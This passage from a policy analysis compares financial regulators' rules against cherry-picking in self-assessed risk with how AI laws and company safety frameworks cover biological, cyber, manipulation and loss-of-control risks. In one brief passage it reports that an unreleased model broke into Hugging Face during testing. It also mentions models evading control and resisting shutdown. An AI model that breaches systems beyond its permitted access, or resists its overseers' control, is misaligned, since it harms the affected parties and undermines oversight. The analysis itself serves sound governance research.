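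The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. The code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that all its signatories must assess. These match the four categories in the running example, except that the code includes biological misuse in a wider category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

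California's SB 53 covers less. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count:

| Risk category | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Covered, as part of CBRN | Expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon |
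| Cyber misuse | Covered | Cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Covered | A model evading its developer's or user's control, or committing serious crimes without oversight |

California's definition may exclude a hacker who directs a model through each step of an attack, and it almost certainly excludes a campaign to manipulate an election.

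*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed developers' frameworks must be. The law has inspired similar ones in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), which both take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

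A developer under these laws cannot skip a listed risk, but it can decide how strict to be about it. Two developers could both cover biological misuse, yet one might strengthen its safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the other only once a model can help an expert invent a new one. A developer also gains little from a mild result, because the state has set no heavier obligation that the result would replace.

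The EU code contains one narrow exception. Signatories must have independent experts evaluate a model for each systemic risk, unless they can't find qualified evaluators or can show that the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a suitable earlier model. A developer could make this comparison for the risk of manipulation, save the outside evaluators' fee, and still pay for an outside evaluation of cyber misuse. As with Article 6(3), the comparison can only reduce the developer's obligations, so it does harm only if it is wrong.

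SB 53 gives developers a different reason to be selective. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, so they can reduce their risk of a fine by promising less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, however, that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU. Its separate Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

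OpenAI may have an innocent reason for writing two documents, since it uses two definitions of severe harm. Its own definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, far above California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

### Signing part of the EU code

The EU code has three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), and a company can sign some and not others. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

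xAI said that it supports AI safety but that other parts of the Act and code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the statement to July 31, 2025.

xAI signed only the part it liked, the safety chapter, which looks like selective adoption, but it must still comply with the AI Act on transparency and copyright and now has to demonstrate this by other means. It also gave up the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the European Commission offers signatories. By signing the safety chapter, xAI agreed to address all four severe risks. It could not have signed for cyber misuse and left out manipulation.

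### Who decides what auditors examine

Outside audits would limit developers' discretion if somebody else decided what the auditors examine. In the United States, it is unsettled who would decide this. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes the commitment that the White House and several leading developers released as voluntary and a path toward self-regulation. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

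Unless the White House sets the scope of the audit, a company that promises to hire an auditor could use the contract to direct the work to the risks where it expects to do well. The promise itself doesn't determine which risks the auditor will examine. No common standard does either, because the field had not agreed by September 2026 on what a rigorous audit involves (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

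The choice of auditors can also limit what an audit covers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs every role the development team has, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. A team without biologists would presumably struggle to check a developer's work on pathogens, even if the contract included it.

Companies may also influence what auditors publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material, but not merely unfavourable findings. Chiodo objected to any right to redact. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expected redactions to become a political and commercial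 question. Findings about biological and cyber misuse would probably contain the most security-sensitive material, so the public might learn least about the most dangerous categories even if the company acted in good faith.

OpenAI has begun something similar with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists the subjects of these assessments as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These subjects span the four risk categories, so an assessment could examine all three without covering every category in equal depth.

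### Twelve companies' own frameworks

Companies have had much more freedom in their voluntary frameworks. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

In the December 2025 evaluation, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised them at the Seoul summit. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

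| Company | Overall score | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from not committing to practices that at least one competitor had already promised.

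The scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a short document can score below a careless one with a long document, and a company can earn credit for a danger threshold that is far too high. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this evaluation, but AI Lab Watch, an assessment that looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the evaluation, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The evaluators disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores.

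The findings on coverage matter more for selective adoption than the totals do. Nine of the 12 companies monitored two to four risk areas. Only Google DeepMind covered all four areas that the evaluators suggested: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, and AI that does machine-learning research, which the evaluators counted towards loss of control. Most companies did not explain why they left areas out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting their reasons.

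Cohere, which builds AI for businesses, said it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because it found research on them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This is close to the Basel Committee's reason for withdrawing models where banks had too little data. But a bank that loses permission to use a model goes back to the standardised approach and still holds capital, whereas no default applies to a risk that Cohere leaves out of its voluntary framework.

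Uneven coverage therefore shows that companies had discretion, but not that they used it to reduce their legal obligations, because most of these risks carried none. If no category carries legal obligations by default, a company that wants the lightest obligations should promise nothing, yet all 12 promised something. They may have wanted to reassure customers or employees, to prepare for regulation, or to prevent harm.

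In one case, a developer does seem to have acted out of self-interest. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific danger thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, which affects how strictly it treats a risk rather than whether it covers the risk. Even so, a regulator that lets companies write their own thresholds should expect some companies to loosen them when a model comes close to exceeding them.

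### Manipulation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025 two leading developers made opposite decisions about the same risk. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself qualified. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics. It explained that the necessary knowledge is classified, that a weapon requires hard-to-obtain material, and that nobody can study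 the risk fully outside a classified setting.

OpenAI also left persuasion off the research list. It argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its challenges need society-wide solutions. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

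Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the new version. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion from them. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, but was glad overall to see an update. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called persuasion one of the strengths of the original because similar frameworks at other labs did not cover it. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing its criteria but find that it did not explain how the excluded risks fail to meet them.

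The measurability test is suspect because a company that need not track what it can't measure has less reason to learn how to measure it. The same problem came up with strict and lenient defaults. OpenAI did not argue in 2025 that persuasion couldn't be measured, but it came close a year later. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other three risks (cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control) but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It sets out three tiers of danger, with examples, for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It also suggests that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

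The company left manipulation out of its framework while inclusion was optional, then restored it in very little detail once it was required. The public document is only a summary, so the EU may have a fuller version. Still, the change suggests that a company can add a risk category to its framework because the law lists it, without assessing it in much depth.

Google DeepMind (2025) presented its new manipulation threshold as part of an effort to stay ahead of emerging risks. The threshold concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) later described an experiment that randomly assigns people to a comparison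 group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. The researchers measure attitudes before and after, and look for changes in behaviour.

Google DeepMind also calls its threshold exploratory, but it kept the category in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. A review of that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called it an improvement but said it still relied on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

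The timing makes it hard to infer motives. OpenAI dropped persuasion three months before the EU published its code, so it was not escaping an existing obligation. Google added manipulation about two months after saying it would sign the code, so it may have been preparing for a duty rather than volunteering. But now that Google DeepMind runs manipulation experiments, another large developer would find it harder to argue that research on manipulation is too immature for testing before release.

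### What an exemption would be worth

Developers would apply for an exemption only if it saved them more than the assessment cost. There are few public figures for the cost of AI safeguards, but OpenAI gave one in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had started to monitor its most capable training runs closely enough to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing those runs needed. On a run that would otherwise use $100 million of computing, monitoring would cost about $20 million. If a regulator required such monitoring by default and waived it for developers that assessed their cyber risk as low, many would find the assessment worth paying for.

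OpenAI imposed this burden on itself, partly because of its own assessment. In August it concluded that its Astra model might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber danger, and it paused work on the model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level and that it needed stronger safeguards. A company that wanted the lightest possible obligations would have tried to reach a different conclusion.

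Even this example has a weakness, because OpenAI can change its own rules. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. As Astra approached that level, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building. The new rules may well be better, but a bank could not revise the Basel formula when it produced an inconvenient risk weight.

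The new monitoring also followed a failure of self-assessment. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

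## Rules against selective adoption and how they would apply to AI

Financial regulators have written several rules to stop firms from assessing only the risks that suit them, and each rule blocks a particular way of doing this. No AI law contains such rules, because no AI developer yet holds a self-assessment permission like a bank's. The AI versions are therefore inferred from the financial rules, and some would work much worse for AI than for banks.

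### Covering a whole category

The Basel Committee requires a bank that uses IRB for part of an asset class to extend it across the whole class, so the bank cannot use its own estimates for mortgages with large deposits and leave the riskier mortgages on the standardised weights.

An AI developer could do the same inside one category. Suppose its model needs 6 units against cyber misuse, 1 against phishing and 5 against attacks on software, while the default of 8 provides 4 for each. If the developer assessed only phishing, it would owe 1 + 4 = 5 units, one fewer than its model needs. Under a whole-category rule, it would owe 6. The rule would also have to cover every way of accessing the model. Otherwise, a developer could assess its consumer chatbot and leave the version it sells to programmers, which may have fewer restrictions, on the default.

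The rule fails if firms can influence the boundaries between categories. The Basel Committee requires banks to show that they sort their loans into classes appropriately and consistently over time. Firms may also ask for narrower classes. When the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the UK, consulted on its own version of the rules, one respondent asked it to split company lending into two classes, one for large and financial companies and one for all others. The respondent had a technical reason, since banks may not use the advanced version of IRB for the first group, but the PRA refused. An AI regulator would get similar requests, often with good technical reasons, and each split would give developers another choice about what to assess themselves.

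### The order of a roll-out

Basel requires banks to base their roll-out plans on what is practical rather than on what lowers their capital charge. This is meant to stop them from starting with the portfolios that save them capital and delaying the rest. The UK's final rules, set out in the PRA's *Comparison of final and near-final rules*, repeat the requirement almost word for word.

The EU's earlier capital law, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), gave supervisors more of the work. They had to set conditions to stop banks from using a phased roll-out "selectively for the purposes of achieving reduced own funds requirements". Banks new to IRB also had to stay able to calculate standardised capital for all their exposures until the supervisor was reasonably certain that they would complete the roll-out. This made it easier for a supervisor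 to return a bank to the standardised approach if its roll-out stalled.

An AI regulator could avoid judging motives by setting the order itself. The table gives the running example's total obligation as the developer adds one category at a time, ignoring the cost of assessments:

| Categories assessed | Mildest first | Most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 |
| One | 26 | 38 |
| Two | 24 | 40 |
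| Three | 26 | 38 |
| All four | 32 | 32 |

If the developer can start with its mildest category, it will want to stop after two categories. If it has to start with the most severe, its total stays above the default until it has finished, so it has a reason to finish quickly. This order doesn't penalise a safer developer. If its needs were 2, 3, 5 and 6, its total would fall at every step, from 32 to 30, 27, 22 and finally 16.

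But the developer in the table would never begin, because it would pay for four assessments and extra precautions and still owe the 32 units it owed at the start. The regulator would also have to guess which category is most severe before anyone has assessed it. The simplest solution is one fixed order for the whole industry, perhaps with biological misuse first, although that would be wrong for some models.

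Deadlines also need enforcement, and the UK seems not to have enforced its limit on unfinished roll-outs. Instead of setting a deadline in years, an AI regulator could let a developer's permission to assess its own risks lapse with each major new model unless the developer added the next risk category.

### Moving risk to another company

The €1 million loan with a 2% chance of default requires €91,888 of capital under IRB and €80,000 under the standardised approach. If a bank on IRB sold this loan to a sister bank on the standardised approach, the group would need €11,888 less capital while still owning the loan. During a roll-out, Basel bans capital relief for such deals, including asset sales and cross guarantees (where companies in a group guarantee each other's debts).

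An AI developer could try something similar by releasing its most dangerous model through a subsidiary that holds no permission. The developer would keep the lighter obligations it had earned on its other models, and the subsidiary would have only the default obligations. To prevent this, a regulator could attach obligations to the model and everything built from it, whichever company in the group releases it.

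Even so, a rule confined to one group would miss much of the problem. When a bank sells a loan to an unrelated buyer, the bank no longer bears the loss if the borrower defaults. But when a developer licenses a model to an unrelated company, it may reduce its own obligations while the public faces the same danger, so the AI rule would have to cover outside partners too. It should also omit Basel's condition that the deal be "designed to" reduce the requirement, since a developer can nearly always give a commercial reason for a licence.

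### Returning to the default

A firm can be selective over time as well as between categories. Suppose three successive models need 4, 7 and 12 units of precautions against cyber misuse, and the default requirement is 8 for each. A developer that could switch freely would assess the first two models itself and return to the default for the third. It would be required to take 4 + 7 + 8 = 19 units of precautions, although the three models need 23.

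Basel blocks this by allowing a voluntary return only in extraordinary circumstances. The UK version is more detailed. The PRA requires the bank to show that it isn't returning to reduce its capital requirement, that the nature and complexity of its exposures make the change necessary, and that the change wouldn't materially harm its solvency or risk management. One respondent wanted the main test to be whether the bank could reasonably model the loans. The PRA refused because it wanted to stop banks from switching back and forth to keep their requirements low. Under a similar EU rule, *Reversion to the standard formula*, insurers need approval and a justified reason to go back.

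A ban on returning to the default is more important for AI than for banking. A bank's loans become riskier in a recession and safer in a recovery, whereas AI models have become steadily more capable, so a developer should expect its own assessment to exceed the default eventually. The ban would then hold it to the higher figure. It would also discourage some developers from applying for a permission. If the third model needed 14 units instead of 12, a developer would owe 25 units with a permission and 24 on the default, so a developer that foresaw this would have reason not to apply.

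The regulator must still be able to end a permission when a test stops working. But if the developer then returns to the default, it has an incentive to let its tests deteriorate. A safer rule would require the higher of the default and the last assessment the regulator accepted. A developer whose last accepted figure was 12, above the default, would stay at 12 until it had a better test.

### Linking two categories

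Basel lets banks choose which kinds of specialised lending, such as project finance, to model, but one rule makes permission for one kind of loan depend on another. A bank should not move high-volatility commercial real estate to the advanced version of IRB without also moving its material loans on income-producing property. High-volatility lending includes loans to build offices that have no tenants yet, while income-producing property includes finished offices that repay their loans from rent.

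The Basel Committee gives no reason for the link, but the fixed weights suggest one. The UK's table has these weights for the two kinds of loan, leaving aside reductions for short or unusually safe loans:

| Grade | Income-producing property | High-volatility property |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 95% |
| Good | 90% | 120% |
| Satisfactory | 115% | 140% |
| Weak | 250% | 250% |

A bank with unusually safe construction loans has more to gain from replacing the weights in the right-hand column. The link prevents it from replacing only those weights and keeping its other property loans on weights that may be too low for them. The link works in only one direction, so a bank can still model income-producing property alone. The link is unnecessary in the UK, because the final rules there do not let banks use their own estimates for either kind of loan.

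For AI, the regulator could allow a developer to assess its mildest category only if it also assesses its most severe one. In the running example, these are manipulation and biological misuse, and the developer can choose freely whether to assess the other two:

| Developer's choice | Manipulation | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Biological misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, no link | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
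| With the link, cyber only | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 30 |
| With the link, all but loss of control | 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 30 |

The link raises the lowest possible total from 24 to 30 units, while the true need is 32. But the developer can reach 30 in two ways, and only one provides the missing 6 units against biological misuse. Manipulation and biological misuse together need 16 units under either method, so the developer gains nothing from assessing the pair. If each assessment takes 3 units, the developer will assess nothing and leave biological misuse at 8.

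A broader link would work better. If a developer had to assess biological misuse before it could assess anything else, it could reach 30 only by accepting the full 14 units there. That would save it just 2 units in total, so even modest assessment costs would keep it on the default.

The regulator also has to link the right categories. If it linked manipulation to loss of control, the developer would assess both, along with cyber misuse, and owe 2 + 6 + 10 + 8 = 26. If it linked manipulation to cyber misuse, the total would stay at 24. A link makes the regulator rely on the developer's assessment of the more severe category. That could be acceptable for biological misuse if the tests are good enough, but the tests for loss of control probably aren't.

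### The UK's test for leaving a class out

The UK will be stricter than Basel about letting banks leave out an entire asset class. Under the PRA's rules, a bank with IRB permission needs further permission to leave out a whole class, and it must meet at least one of three conditions:

- The standardised approach does not give a significantly lower capital requirement for the class than IRB would.
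- The bank cannot reasonably model the loans.
- The loans are immaterial.

The PRA wanted to make IRB easier for smaller banks to adopt while limiting cherry-picking. It made no substantive changes to this policy in the final rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). The rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (A&O Shearman, *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards*, 2026), so nobody knows yet how well they will work.

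In the first condition, "significantly lower" means less than 95% of the IRB figure. A bank that estimates €100 million of risk-weighted assets for a class under IRB can leave the class out under this condition if the standardised figure is at least €95 million. The supervisor compares the two figures and doesn't have to work out the bank's motive.

In the running example, the test blocks the developer's preferred choice. The default of 8 is 80% of the amount required for loss of control and 57% of the amount required for biological misuse, so the developer would have to assess both. Its lowest total would then be the full 32 units. With other numbers, the total could fall slightly short, but if the estimates are accurate, it can never be less than 95% of what full coverage would require.

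The difficulty is that the firm has to estimate the risk in a category where it has no approved method. The PRA asks the bank for a reasonable estimate. A developer that estimated its need against biological misuse at 8.4 units instead of 14 would pass, since 8 is just over 95% of 8.4. The test therefore turns a problem of selective adoption into one of biased estimates. That is still an improvement, because a supervisor can check the firm's filed figure for errors.

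The second condition could be a larger loophole. A bank can meet it by showing that it lacks data and can't reasonably obtain it in time, that the loans are too complex to model under the rules, or that IRB wouldn't measure the risk much better than the standardised approach. But a bank can't cite missing data if it failed to collect what earlier rules required. An AI developer could give any of these reasons for not assessing loss of control itself. If the regulator agreed, loss of control would stay at 8 units instead of 10, and the developer's total would be 30.

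The exclusion for missing data works because banks already have a duty to collect the data. AI developers would need a similar duty to run certain tests and keep the results. Otherwise, a developer could avoid testing a dangerous capability and then say it had too little evidence to assess the capability.

The third condition sets a threshold for Basel's exemption for immaterial loans. Under the UK rules, a class is immaterial if it makes up no more than 5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets for credit risk, measured under the standardised approach. The limit applies to each class separately, so a bank could apparently leave out three classes that make up 4% each.

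The UK has a tighter limit for leaving out part of a class. The PRA first proposed 5% of the class, but five respondents objected that they would have to build models for portfolios they considered immaterial. The limit would also have treated portfolios of the same size differently, since €50 million of risk-weighted assets is 2.5% of a €2 billion class but 10% of a €500 million class. The PRA therefore adopted a cumulative limit of 5% across all the classes in which the bank has IRB permission. It decided against a higher limit within each class because that could have made cherry-picking easier. A bank also can't leave most of a class on the standardised approach under this exemption.

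AI regulators could do without an exemption for small categories. In the running example, each of the four categories accounts for 25% of the default obligations, far above a 5% limit. A percentage limit could also exempt a serious danger if its default obligations are too low. Biological misuse makes up 25% of the default obligations but 44% of the precautions the model needs.

The UK's previous rules, *Conditions for permanent partial use*, mostly listed kinds of exposure that a bank could leave out. These included loans to British public bodies, loans within a banking group, and loans to governments or banks where the bank had few such borrowers and a rating system would be unduly burdensome. A list like this would suit AI less well than the new conditions, because a regulator would have to update it whenever a new kind of risk appeared.

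### Written reasons for trading desks

Banks also choose where to use internal models for trading losses, desk by desk. A desk is a group of traders with its own strategy and set of positions. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank must list the desks for which it wants model approval and those it wants to leave out, and explain its choices in writing. It may not leave out a desk because the standardised requirement is lower. Any desk it leaves out is ineligible for at least a year after the latest approval.

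The ban again depends on the bank's motive, but the supervisor can check the written explanation. If a bank wrote that a desk lacked data, and an inspector later found three years of complete daily records, the supervisor could show that the explanation was false without proving the bank's motive. A regulator could likewise require an AI developer to explain every category it leaves on the default. If the developer wrote that it had no usable test for biological misuse, the regulator could later find evidence of one in the developer's test logs.

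UK rules require similar explanations for loans. In *Partial use and reversion to less sophisticated approaches* (2024), the PRA expects a bank to document its policy for choosing which exposures to exempt, submit the policy with its application and apply it consistently. Under the PRA's *Annex XXII credit risk IRB disclosure instructions*, banks must disclose which kinds of exposure they have permission to leave out permanently and which are in a roll-out plan. These rules would be easy to copy for AI, and they would be useful because most AI companies have not explained why their voluntary frameworks omit certain risks. However, a firm could disclose that it left out a category without revealing how much it saved.

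The one-year exclusion stops a bank from adding a desk as soon as the desk's modelled requirement falls. It would do little to correct the shortfall in the running example, because the developer never wants to assess biological misuse and would not mind being excluded for a year. The rule would mainly affect a developer that had improved its tests and wanted to use them. A year is also a long time in AI, since a company may release several models in a year.

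Basel's rules for trading desks are more useful for what happens after approval. Every quarter, the bank must test whether the model predicted the size of each desk's losses and whether it explains the desk's profits and losses. A desk must keep passing these tests to keep its permission. If a risk factor, such as a certain price or interest rate, fails a separate eligibility test, the bank can't use its ordinary model for that factor and must calculate the loss under stressed conditions.

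An AI regulator could apply the same idea within a category. Suppose a developer has good tests of its model's hacking ability but can't estimate how many criminals would use the model. The regulator could accept the test results while supplying a deliberately pessimistic figure for the number of criminals. The developer would then have an incentive to gather evidence for a lower number, and could not gain by leaving out the part it can't estimate. But unlike a trading desk, the developer has no record of losses to check its overall assessment against every quarter.

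### Partial models in insurance

Solvency II, the EU's capital law for insurers, explicitly lets them choose which categories of risk to assess with their own models. By default, they use a standard formula made up of risk modules, most of which have sub-modules. According to *General provisions for the approval of full and partial internal models*, published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, an insurer may use its own model for one or more modules or sub-modules.

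Article 113 of the law, reproduced in EIOPA's *Specific provisions for the approval of partial internal models*, sets extra conditions. The insurer must justify the model's limited scope and be able to combine the model with the standard formula by design. The resulting capital requirement must also reflect the insurer's risks more appropriately. If the model covers only part of a module, supervisors may require a realistic plan to extend it to most of the insurer's business in that module. An insurer might model its storm losses but use the standard formula for earthquakes because its customers live near a fault. A supervisor could then ask for a plan to extend the model to earthquakes.

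Supervisors may demand a plan to extend this kind of partial model, but they don't have to, and they cannot demand that it cover other modules. In the UK, the PRA's *Transitional Plan to Extend the Scope of the Model* requires an insurer with such a model to be able to submit a plan if the PRA requests one. For AI, the same rule would stop a developer from assessing only phishing within cyber misuse, but it would not require a developer that applied to assess only manipulation to assess biological misuse as well.

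The condition that the result must reflect the firm's risks better could matter more, but it is ambiguous when applied to AI. In the running example, if the firm assesses only manipulation and cyber misuse itself, the total becomes less accurate, falling from the correct 32 units to 24. A regulator that looked at the total would reject the application. A regulator that looked at each category would approve it, because the figures for manipulation and cyber misuse would become accurate and the other two would not change. Looking at the total suits capital, but AI precautions are not interchangeable, so looking at each category suits them better, although it allows selective adoption.

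Solvency II also lets a supervisor order an insurer to use an internal model if the insurer's risks differ significantly from the standard formula's assumptions. Under Article 119, reproduced in EIOPA's *Significant deviations from the assumptions underlying the standard formula calculation*, the order can cover the whole capital requirement or only the relevant modules, and the supervisor must give reasons.

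The power to order an assessment addresses selective adoption more directly than the rules about applications, because it applies even to a firm that never asks for permission. If an AI regulator ordered the developer in the example to assess biological misuse, the lowest total would rise from 24 to 30 units. If it also ordered an assessment of loss of control, the lowest total would be 32. But the regulator would first need evidence that the default was too low, and the developer would have little reason to provide it.

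### Assessment without reliance

A regulator could get that evidence by requiring developers to assess every category and report the results, while letting the results lower their obligations only in the categories where the tests are reliable. The regulator would then learn about the risks that a developer would rather leave on the default. This arrangement is an inference, because no source proposes it for AI in combination with permissions by category. Insurers already work under part of it. They must assess their own risks and solvency regularly, and again without delay after a significant change in their risks, and report the results to their supervisors. Under Article 45 of Solvency II, as reproduced by EIOPA, the assessment "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement", and supervisors can adjust that requirement only under other provisions.

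In the running example, a developer with permission to self-assess only manipulation and cyber misuse would still be required to provide 24 units, but its reports would show the shortfalls in the other two categories. The regulator could then raise the default or order the developer to add the missing precautions.

The reporting duty would have to apply to every developer, including those that don't seek permission. If it applied only to those that did, the developer in the example would stay on the default, because the four assessments would cost 12 units (3 each) and save at most 8. But a developer that has to pay for every assessment anyway will seek permission wherever the result is even slightly below the default. It would then apply for cyber misuse, where the saving of 2 units would not have covered the cost of the assessment. If the regulator collected the reports and did nothing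 with them, the duty would increase selective adoption.

Developers would also have a reason to understate the risks they report. If reporting 14 units led to an order for 6 more, a developer would prefer to report 8. The regulator could promise never to act on individual reports, but then it would know about dangerous shortfalls and have to leave them in place.

As a compromise, the regulator could use the reports mainly to set the default for the whole industry. Suppose ten developers report how much protection they need against biological misuse, and the regulator sets the default at the average. A developer that reports 8 instead of 14 lowers the average by only 0.6 units, so it gains much less from understating its own risk. With only four developers, the average would fall by 1.5 units, and few developers are at the frontier. An average would also leave the most dangerous models with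 too little protection, so the regulator would need to add a margin and keep the power to issue orders in severe cases.

Developers might also run fewer tests, just as the bank in Leitner and Yilmaz's model builds fewer models of its own under full inspection. The regulator could specify a minimum set of tests and have outsiders run some of them. It could also require developers to hand over results they already have, including results from tests run for their own security teams. Concealing such a result would then be a clear violation, unlike choosing a favourable category.

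A risk category can be worth assessing even if it is measured too poorly for self-assessment to lower a developer's obligations, because evidence of danger is often more reliable than evidence of safety.

### Which rules suit AI

The table compares the rules that change which categories the developer assesses, again without assessment costs:

| Rule | Lowest total under the rule | Units against biological misuse | Applies without a request for permission? |
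|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 24 | 8 | No |
| Manipulation linked to biological misuse | 30 | 8 or 14 | No |
| All permissions linked to biological misuse | 30 | 14 | No |
| UK-style 95% test | 32 | 14 | No |
| Order to assess biological misuse | 30 | 14 | Yes |

The last column matters most for this developer. Under the 95% test it would owe 32 units, the same as on the default, and would also have to pay for the assessments. It would therefore not apply, and without the order biological misuse would stay at 8 units. This makes a universal reporting duty combined with the power to issue orders the most promising arrangement for AI. The 95% test would be a useful addition for developers that seek permission, because the regulator could compare the default with figures it already has.

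Having only a few categories makes some of the other rules easier to use. Four categories form only six pairs, so a regulator could consider the link between each pair. It could also read a written explanation for every omitted category, which would be much harder to do for a bank with dozens of trading desks. But having fewer categories also makes each one broader, so the whole-category rule becomes demanding. A developer might have to assess every form of cyber misuse before it could use a good test for one of them.

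Rules that depend on a developer's motive are the weakest, whether they concern a roll-out plan, a transfer or a return to the default, because the developer can often give an honest technical reason for a choice that also saves it money. A regulator could keep such a rule for the rare case in which an internal message reveals the real reason, but should not rely on it. It would do better to set the order of a roll-out, apply obligations to every version of a model, and require the higher of two figures when a permission ends.

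New risks are a harder problem because all these rules depend on an existing list of categories. Under Basel, exposures that an IRB bank can't classify generally have a risk weight of 100% if the Basel Committee specifies no IRB treatment for them, so an unforeseen kind of asset still requires capital. AI laws could similarly set a default for any serious risk outside the listed categories. Since nobody can design a specific safeguard against an unknown danger, this default would have to consist of general precautions, such as gradual release, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model.

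The regulator would also need to know when a new category appears. The PRA expects an IRB bank that buys a significant new business to discuss whether to extend IRB in stages to that business's loans. The comparable event for an AI developer is a model gaining a dangerous ability that nobody had planned for. The developer would probably discover the ability first, so it should have to report it promptly and keep the new risk on the default until the regulator has decided whether anyone can measure it. Otherwise, a developer could keep its existing permissions for years while its most serious risk belonged to no category.
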